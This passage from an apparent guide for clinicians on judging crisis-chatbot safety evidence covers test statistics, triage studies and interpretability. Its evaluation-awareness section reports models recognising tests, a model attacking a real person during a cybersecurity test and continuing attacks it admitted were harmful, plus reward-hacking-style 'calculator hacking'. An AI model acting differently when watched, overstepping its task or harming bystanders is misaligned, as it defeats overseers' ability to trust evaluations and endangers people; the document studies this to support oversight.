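The cases may also differ from real use. A suite with too few veiled messages, for example, will underestimate the failure rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how OpenAI's models would behave after release. The first used prompts that had caused trouble before. The second took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. For types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half, the first method correctly predicted an increase or decrease 54% of the time, little better than chance, and the second did so 92% of the time.

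The replays also gave failure rates that were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as predicted. An approver should ask whose conversations the company replayed. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone who wants to keep suicidal thoughts private might well use temporary chats or withhold that permission.

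Developers often test many versions of a model on the same suite. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the suite has 300 cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score by luck. If the company released that version, it would use the rule of three to claim a failure rate of at most 1%, even if the true rate were somewhat higher. This is another reason to have outsiders write the final cases after the freeze, and the company should use those cases only once.

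### Why testing can't establish very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight control system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If a system just met this standard, testing a single copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

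Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the worst faults tend to appear first and the rest show up less and less often. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the faults in six experimental programs and calculated that finding the last necessary fault alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in a different way in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has passed 1,000 tests and will meet 15,000 crises in its first week has only about a 6% chance of getting through that week without a failure.

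*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many test miles self-driving cars would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If there were some deaths, measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

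Most of the large amount of driving evidence that now exists came from carrying the public. Waymo's cars had driven 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). Evidence about more common events arrives sooner. In Atlanta, Waymo needed 5.4 million miles to show a statistically significant reduction in crashes that caused an injury. Likewise, the developer of a crisis chatbot could measure how often the chatbot omits the helpline long before measuring any effect on deaths.

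The chatbot is also easier to test than an aircraft. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is a far more modest target than 1 in a billion, and a company can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for systems that rarely have to respond and are quick to test, but they point out that someone must also decide whether each answer was correct. If three clinicians each spent 15 minutes on every one of 30,000 conversations, the grading would take 22,500 hours, more than ten years of full-time work for one person.

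An LLM judge is much faster but misses some failures. If it catches 80% of them and the misses are random, 30,000 passes support a failure rate below about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a judge that misses nothing. But if the judge always accepts a warm reply that never asks about danger, even a million passes provide no evidence about that kind of failure.

### Using what is known before the tests

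The rule of three uses only the test results. Bayesian methods start with a *prior*, which states how likely the assessor thought each possible failure rate was before testing, and update it with the results.

The prior is hard to justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior and can be dangerously wrong. It proposes a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

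Suppose a panel needs the chatbot's failure rate to be at most 1 in 1,000. Before testing, it is 90% confident that the developers have done much better and achieved 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic assumption about the other 10% is that the failure rate is just over the required limit. If the chatbot then passes *n* independent tests, the panel's confidence that the requirement is met is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

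With this method, the panel reaches 95% confidence after about 830 passed tests, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. But if the panel starts out only 50% confident, it needs about 3,300 passed tests, so using its prior beliefs does not reduce the testing required.

A company's record can provide some prior confidence, but usually not much. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all *n* previous products met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four successful releases, this is 83%. That figure assumes the new release resembles the old ones, but OpenAI's self-harm scores have both risen and fallen between versions.

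Statisticians disagree about how cautious to be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that assessors should use all the information they have. That is good advice for someone making her own decision, but for an approval, I expect the prior to come largely from the company that wants to sell the product, which is a good reason to prefer a pessimistic one.

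### Looking for failures where they are likely

A tester can learn more from each test by focusing on cases the model is likely to fail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that failures on simple math problems were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. They used a small number of tests to learn which inputs tended to cause failures, tested those inputs more often, and weighted the results by how common each input was in the full set. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many tests to reach the same precision.

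Clinicians could make a similar calculation for crisis messages. Suppose veiled messages late in long conversations make up 5% of real crises, and the chatbot fails 2% of them. Those failures add 0.05 × 2%, or 0.1 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. The result depends on the 5% figure, and such a figure is much harder to establish for crises than for math problems where the researchers define every possible input.

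Another approach is to send the same message many times. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was sent once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was sent 10,000 times. To reduce the number of attempts needed, the researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. They could then estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. An outside clinician can't use this method herself because it requires access to the model's internals.

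Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use repeated attempts to predict failures that the tests have not yet produced. They estimate the probability *p* that each message will cause a failure, convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and look at the ten highest scores. The highest score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of messages, so a tester who has tried only 900 messages can extend the line to forecast the highest score among, say, 90,000.

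Of the forecasts of that size about dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful for deciding whether a problem deserves more testing, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 80 failures a year instead of eight. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword rather than judging whole answers. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that future messages would resemble the tested ones.

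Newer methods have similar limits. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can estimate the probability of rare behaviors with as few as 200 tests and no access to the model's internals. But the paper uses artificially generated prompts, measures only excessively long or repetitive answers, and warns that its probabilities are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

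### Making each failure less harmful

A company that can't show that failures are extremely rare can design the service to tolerate more frequent ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A plant that needs better protection must also have separate safety mechanisms.

A separate classifier could back up the chatbot by displaying a helpline banner. Suppose the chatbot fails in 1 in 1,000 crises and the classifier fails in 1 in 10. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1 in 10,000 crises. They probably aren't independent, because a veiled message is hard for both to recognize. If the classifier fails in half of the crises where the chatbot fails, both fail in 1 in 2,000. The company should therefore test the classifier on the chatbot's actual failures.

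A gradual release also limits harm while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars in which each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger deployment. If the chatbot were first released to 1% of its 10 million users, about 150 crises would come up each week, and reaching 3,000 would take 20 weeks. This works only if someone reliably detects the failures, and the people in those crises would still bear the risk.

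### Questions to ask about a pass rate

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot passed 4,995 of 5,000 crisis tests, or 99.9%. A domain expert can ask the following questions without any knowledge of machine learning:

- *What is the upper limit?* With five failures in 5,000 independent tests, the 95% upper limit is about 0.21%, twice the observed failure rate.
- *What counts as one test?* If it is a single reply and a typical crisis conversation has 20 replies, about 2% of conversations could contain a failure.
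- *How many different cases are there?* If the suite has 250 cases in 20 wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5, it is worth about 476 independent tests.
- *Where did the cases come from?* The expert should ask which real users they represent and who is missing.
- *How many versions of the model has the company tried on these cases?* A result on new cases is worth more.
- *Did the company fix the number of tests in advance, and did it leave any results out?* Conversations that ended in a technical error may be failures from the user's point of view.
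- *Who graded the replies, and how many known failures does that grader catch?*
- *What do the five failures have in common?* If all five came from 100 conversations with people who had already taken an overdose, the chatbot failed 5% of the people in that situation.

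## Why behavior under test can differ from behavior in use

A company could answer all of those questions well and still release a chatbot that behaves differently with the public. The company's test may require a kind of answer that no user would ask for. Real users may describe their situation badly or ignore good advice. The chatbot will also receive messages unlike any in the test, and it may respond differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

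### An exam question and a frightened message

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its ChatGPT feature for health questions. Two days later, researchers from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing whether it would send people with medical emergencies to the emergency room. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as lab results and vital signs. The researchers sent each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lacking insurance. They compared the level of urgency in each of the 960 replies with the level three physicians had chosen using published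 guidelines.

In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. It typically told these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency room. It also made the opposite error, recommending a doctor's visit in 65% of its replies about complaints that patients could safely monitor at home.

The 52% under-triage rate comes from 33 errors in 64 replies to variants of four cases. Two cases described a worsening asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested ChatGPT Health on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, and all 128 replies were right. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%. Neither is an estimate of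 how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of cases, and variants of the same case are not independent tests.

The prompt was also unlike anything a patient would write. It required the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the ER now), use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. When a reviewer asked whether they had tried other wordings, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had not. They argued that their error rate was probably a lower bound because real patients' messages would be less complete and less clear.

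Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They ran the original 60 cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each case in a patient's voice without changing the facts, and had a physician check the rewrites. Here are the results for the four emergency cases:

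| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions, answer in prose | 35% |
| Patient-style message, answer in prose | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer as a letter | 21% |

Across all 60 cases, the format made much less difference, with accuracy between 79% and 84%. An approver who saw only the overall score would have missed the large change in the emergencies.

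Every prose answer that counted as a miss told the patient to see a doctor the same day or soon after. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two LLM judges had to give such advice a single letter, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the "if", so they often gave it a C. About 60% of the prose answers to all the cases depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

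A physician should read these replies before accepting either paper's conclusion. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider ketoacidosis an emergency by definition, so they count same-day advice as an error. The physician who audited a sample of the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues judged same-day advice appropriate in the sample's ketoacidosis and asthma examples. The disagreement is partly about the specification, and more testing won't settle it.

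The original study shows that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026 and with this prompt, often recommended too little urgency for one kind of asthma attack. The reply shows that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, not the product. They also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, since each format produced new answers. In the March version of their paper, they attributed the errors to the format rather than the models' ability. In the latest version, they withdraw the general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage.

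The Mount Sinai researchers also tested the alert that directs users to the 988 crisis line. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes a senior author who called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", because they appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when people said how they intended to hurt themselves. The paper's tables show a less consistent pattern. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 replies to people who had identified a method, 23 of 96 replies to people with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 replies to people with passive thoughts. All 16 came from one version of one scenario, and all 23 came from another scenario, which is titled "passive" but classified as "active" in the tables.

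Seven scenarios are too few to show that the alerts generally appear less often when the risk is higher, and the researchers described the alerts as unpredictably inconsistent in their response to reviewers. A better-supported and more worrying finding is that the alert failed to appear in 80 of 96 replies to people who had identified a method. The text of those replies may still have urged people to get help, so an approver should ask for separate results for the alert and the reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the alerts, and their criticism of the triage scores doesn't explain these failures.

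A company can narrow the format gap by running each case in several formats and reporting every result. It can also script the patient's answers in advance, so the chatbot can ask questions and then revise its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this the most important missing experiment. A cardiologist could easily write such a script for the person with the tight chest and aching jaw, including when the pain began and whether it gets worse on the stairs. But unlike a scripted patient, real patients often fail to answer questions clearly.

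### What people do with the advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models working alone with members of the public using the same models. In the randomized study, led from the University of Oxford, 1,298 UK adults worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

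When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than the control group.

Much of the models' knowledge didn't reach participants through the conversation. Participants often left out important details, and when a model did mention the right condition, participants didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

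Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results did not predict where the real people would fail. This is a problem for VERA-MH and other test suites in which language models play the users.

The participants in the Oxford study imagined an illness, and the models date from 2024. Current models contain more knowledge and may generate better questions. The study is still good evidence that a model's score alone can't replace a measurement with people. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary by a patient-safety physician in San Francisco, makes a similar point, calling real-world triage the "litmus test" for these tools.

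For the crisis chatbot, suppose 80% of people in crisis write enough for a good clinician to recognize the danger, the chatbot offers a helpline to 99% of those people, and 60% of the people who receive the number contact someone. About 48% (0.80 × 0.99 × 0.60) then get help this way. Improving the chatbot's 99% to 99.9% would raise that total by less than half a percentage point. Finding wording that persuades more people to call would do far more good. These figures are illustrative, but the usual test suite measures only how often the chatbot offers the helpline when the danger is recognizable.

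The best way to narrow this gap is a randomized study with members of the public that measures what each person finally decides. For suicidal crises, people who have been through one in the past could act out conversations, with a clinician on hand. Researchers could measure whether participants noticed the helpline, understood the advice and said they would follow it. They would still know little about people in acute danger now, who are the hardest to study ethically. A company also rarely learns what users did after closing the window, so even good monitoring after release leaves some of this gap open.

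### New hospitals and new kinds of message

A model can pass its developer's tests and then fail elsewhere, even if nobody changes it. A well-known medical example is a sepsis warning model from Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals wanted an early warning because prompt treatment saves lives. Hundreds had adopted Epic's model before outsiders published a large test of it.

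*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of that test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a patient who did not. On this measure, a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

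A clinician can judge the practical results more easily. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Differences in how each side defined sepsis and when it counted a prediction as useful may explain part of the gap from Epic's figures. A physician could have asked about both before her hospital started using the model.

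*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan study, suggests one reason for the high early scores. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians began acting on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as a coin toss. It seems to have relied partly on signs that staff were already worried, such as the tests they had ordered, and a warning is of little use by that point.

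A crisis detector could have the same weakness. If most of its test conversations include the word "suicide", it can score well by finding that word, but by then almost any system would respond correctly. The approver should ask what share of at-risk people the detector identified before they said anything explicit about suicide. That share could be much lower than the reported sensitivity, and it would better show what the detector adds.

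The ChatGPT Health study contains a more recent example, in which only the content of the message changed. In one scenario, a person had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. When the message gave only symptoms and history, the 988 crisis-line alert appeared in all 16 replies. When it also included lab results and vital signs, the alert appeared in none, although the added data gave no clinical reason to withhold it. In another scenario, the extra data had the opposite effect, and the alert appeared in 16 of 16 replies with the data and 7 of 16 without. A clinic that tested its chatbot on short messages and then let patients paste in their medical records could find that the alert appeared either more or less often than it had in testing.

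Comments from other people can also change the advice. In the study's borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health shifted its recommendation in 3.3% of replies without a biasing remark and 13.3% with one. About half of these shifts were toward less urgent care. A person who mentions that their brother told them to stop being dramatic might therefore get different advice from someone who reports the same symptoms without such a comment.

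To narrow the gap between testing and use, a company can take cases the chatbot handles well and add material that should make no difference, such as lab results, a relative's opinion, a recipe or an hour of homework help. Clinicians are good at choosing such material. The clinic should also test the chatbot on its own patients' messages, perhaps by first running it alongside staff without showing patients its replies.

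Local testing is slow for rare events. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, about three of a service's 2,000 weekly users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Collecting 300 such cases would take nearly two years, though a mental health clinic would need less time because more of its patients are at risk. By then the company will probably have updated the model, and patients may have found new uses for it. The approval should therefore require new evidence before the clinic adds another language, patient group or source of data.

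### When the model recognizes a test

Hospital staff wash their hands more often when they can see an auditor on the ward. A language model can also respond differently when it recognizes that it is probably being evaluated. Researchers call this recognition test awareness or evaluation awareness. The model needn't intend to deceive anyone. During training, it may have seen many artificial scenarios in which cautious answers scored well, and learned to be cautious when a conversation resembles them.

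The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before companies release them. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

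The 96% figure shows that testers can no longer assume a capable model will mistake their scenarios for real use. But a model can consider that it is in a test without concluding that it is, and it can reach that conclusion without changing its behavior. AISI also did not test replies to people in crisis.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic connected test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36% for three other recent models. This figure comes closer to measuring an effect, but the post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior. An approver needs both, because a model that becomes slightly more polite in a test is a much smaller concern than one that offers a helpline only in a test.

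In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful action against a real person who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's follow-up investigation, which used 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious step in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models took to be real.

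Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model concludes that nobody in a scenario is real, it may do things it would not do to a person. But during the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, so evaluators can't safely dismiss a harmful act just because the model thought it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence. A chatbot's careless reply to a suicidal message should be treated the same way, even if the chatbot replied carelessly because the message resembled a test.

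Suppose a crisis chatbot passes 1,000 tests but mentions in 960 of them that it might be being tested. Only the other 40 passes show how it behaves in conversations it may have taken for real. With no failures in 40 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 7%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000. The 960 passes are still useful evidence, but how useful depends on whether the chatbot behaves the same way when it suspects a test as when it doesn't.

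A company can measure this difference by writing each case in two versions: a short, clear message that looks like a typical test, and an ordinary conversation that contains the same danger along with typing errors, changes of subject and an unrelated request. If clinicians agree that both require the same reply, a large gap in failure rates is a warning, although some of the gap may arise because the longer version is harder. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with OpenAI's models, avoids much of the artificiality.

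A model that never mentions a test may still recognize one. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of the simulated runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified the task as an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. Researchers can also look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal computations, but a clinician would have to take their findings largely on trust.

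### What a model says it would do

A chatbot's account of how it would handle a veiled suicide threat is weak evidence of how it would handle a real one. If a psychiatrist asks, the chatbot will probably give an excellent answer, saying that it would take the remark seriously, ask directly about suicide and offer a helpline. But by asking, she has already told it that suicide is the issue, and recognizing that is often the hardest part of the real conversation.

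AISI's investigation of the July incident shows that what a model says about a situation can differ greatly from what it does. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had been given of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. From the same point, they either let the model continue its task in a simulation or asked it about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not, after about four additions on average, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked just as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed.

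Adding an explicit instruction not to attack worked much better than giving the model the facts alone. With the instruction, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, but that is still a poor result for a safety behavior after a direct prohibition.

Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When researchers instead asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in only three models. All the experiments used difficult cybersecurity tasks, so we can't infer from them how often a crisis chatbot would contradict itself.

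One possible explanation is that training shapes a model's answers to direct questions more successfully than its conduct in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this but could not test it, because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. The explanation fits what an expert should expect of a learned behavior. A model's description of its own conduct is text produced in response to a different kind of message from those it receives during a task, and good training on one kind doesn't guarantee good behavior on the other.

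A model's explanation and its recommendation can differ even within a single reply. In one of the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health identified an early warning sign of respiratory failure in its explanation but recommended waiting. A grader who gave points for the explanation would have rewarded knowledge that didn't help the patient.

An approver can check how far to trust a chatbot's statements about its own behavior by comparing them with what it does. A tester describes 100 cases to the chatbot, asks what it would do in each, and then runs the same 100 cases as full conversations in fresh sessions. Suppose the chatbot says it would offer a helpline in 99 cases but offers one in only 88. It has overstated its reliability, because in at least 11 cases it said it would offer a helpline and then did not. The approver should read those conversations first, because they show where the chatbot can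 describe the right behavior but does not produce it.

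## Explanations and interpretability findings

Knowing why a chatbot behaves well in tests would make an approver less worried about how it behaves outside them. A chatbot that offers a crisis helpline because it detects signs of despair will probably do the same in new conversations with those signs. But if it is responding to the short, solemn style of the test messages, it may fail a man who mentions a suicide plan in the middle of a long chat about taxes. Researchers disagree about whether an approver needs to know the reason for the behavior or only needs a good record of results.

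### Track record or understanding

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before learning how it worked, and psychiatrists have long prescribed lithium although nobody is certain why it steadies mood. A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons used to prefer radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't.

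In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply similar reasoning to medical AI. They argue that a doctor can justifiably trust an algorithm that nobody can follow step by step if it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four signs of reliability: validation against known answers, robustness, a history of successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. A psychiatrist could collect all four for the crisis chatbot: its test results, its results when testers add irrelevant material, the incident record of earlier versions, and her colleagues' verdicts on transcripts.

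Durán and Jongsma also doubt the tools meant to explain opaque models. Such a tool is usually another algorithm, so its user has to trust that its explanation matches what the model did. This is a good reason to test the tool, but not to ignore every explanation, and Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as a further sign of reliability.

Their argument fits a hospital better than a chatbot. They hold that a reliable result does not by itself justify acting on it. For example, two doctors who receive the same warning that a premature baby may develop sepsis can reasonably disagree about giving antibiotics before symptoms appear, so a physician has to weigh each case. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with this difference between being justified in believing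 a result and being justified in acting on it. No physician weighs each case before the crisis chatbot acts, so clinicians have to do the weighing in advance, when they decide what the chatbot should do about each sign of danger.

*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, by Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, proposes judging opaque systems by the risk of using them. A hospital first checks that the system has a scientific case and would work in practice, then weighs its harms against its benefits. A minimal-risk system can go straight into use with monitoring. Riskier systems need human oversight, clinical studies and approval from an ethics committee. The paper places a chatbot that seeks patients' consent for surgery in the middle risk category. At first, the surgeon would review every patient's consent after the conversation with the chatbot.

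The crisis chatbot would belong in the middle or highest category, because people can die if it misses an emergency and there is little evidence of how it affects people in danger. Both categories require humans to oversee the outputs, which is feasible only in a small pilot with a clinician reading along.

The proposal's arithmetic also needs care. Allen and colleagues multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty of the estimate, which they define as 1 divided by confidence. If a panel is only 50% confident in its estimate, the harm counts double. That is sensibly cautious for harms, but they use the same formula for benefits, so a benefit estimated with 50% confidence would also count double. A panel should discount unproven benefits instead.

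The opposing view is that high-stakes systems should be understandable from the start. Durán and Jongsma cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who suggested excluding black boxes from sensitive fields such as medicine. Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability*, a student essay from Santa Clara University, sets out the case for models such as decision trees, whose structure a person can read. An explanation added afterwards can only approximate an opaque model, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. Hackstadt adds that recent research in clinical settings has found that readable models lose little or no accuracy.

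A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why readability can matter. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Defenders of track records are right that the hospital should validate the model for the decision it will inform, but testing that decision would mean sending patients with asthma home to see what happened. A physician who could read "asthma lowers risk" in the model would object before the hospital sent any of them home.

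Rudin's advice to use readable models can apply to parts of the crisis chatbot service, such as a fixed rule that shows the 988 number whenever a message contains the word "suicide". It can't cover the whole service, because a phrase list misses the man who asks how to give away his dog, and nobody knows how to build a readable model that can hold a conversation. The approver therefore has to judge the learned part mainly by its results. An explanation is useful if it leads her to a danger that the tests missed.

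Many critics of after-the-fact explanations also prioritize results. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that such explanations are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients and recommends rigorous validation. Hackstadt prefers readable models but ranks validation above readability, and would reserve after-the-fact explanations for audits of a whole model.

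### Highlighted inputs

The most common explanation in medical imaging is a heatmap, which colors the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. One way to make a heatmap is to cover one patch of an X-ray at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. Another is to calculate how sensitive the prediction is to each part of the image. Similar methods can highlight words in a message.

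A radiologist can see whether the highlighting falls on the lungs, but not what the model picked up there. The model may have detected fluid, or it may have reacted to the brightness of the image. Similarly, a psychiatrist who sees the word "dog" highlighted knows that the word mattered, but not whether the chatbot connected it with someone putting his affairs in order.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a bad model. The researchers randomized 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without heatmaps. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three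 of which came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. They were good explanations because they showed that the model was wrongly relying on age.

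| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. With the biased models, heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost (95% confidence interval for the improvement, −2.7 to 7.2 points). The experiment can't exclude a useful benefit, but it rules out heatmaps fully protecting clinicians from a biased model.

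These clinicians were diagnosing patients, not approving a model. An approver could look through 200 heatmaps only to check whether the color falls on the lungs, and would probably notice if most of them highlighted bones. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this use, though it is where heatmaps seem most likely to help.

Later research has found that explanations satisfy clinicians more reliably than they protect patients. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

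| Outcome | Studies | Studies reporting a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Clinicians trusted the model more | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Explanations reduced uncritical acceptance of errors | 6 | 2 (33%) |

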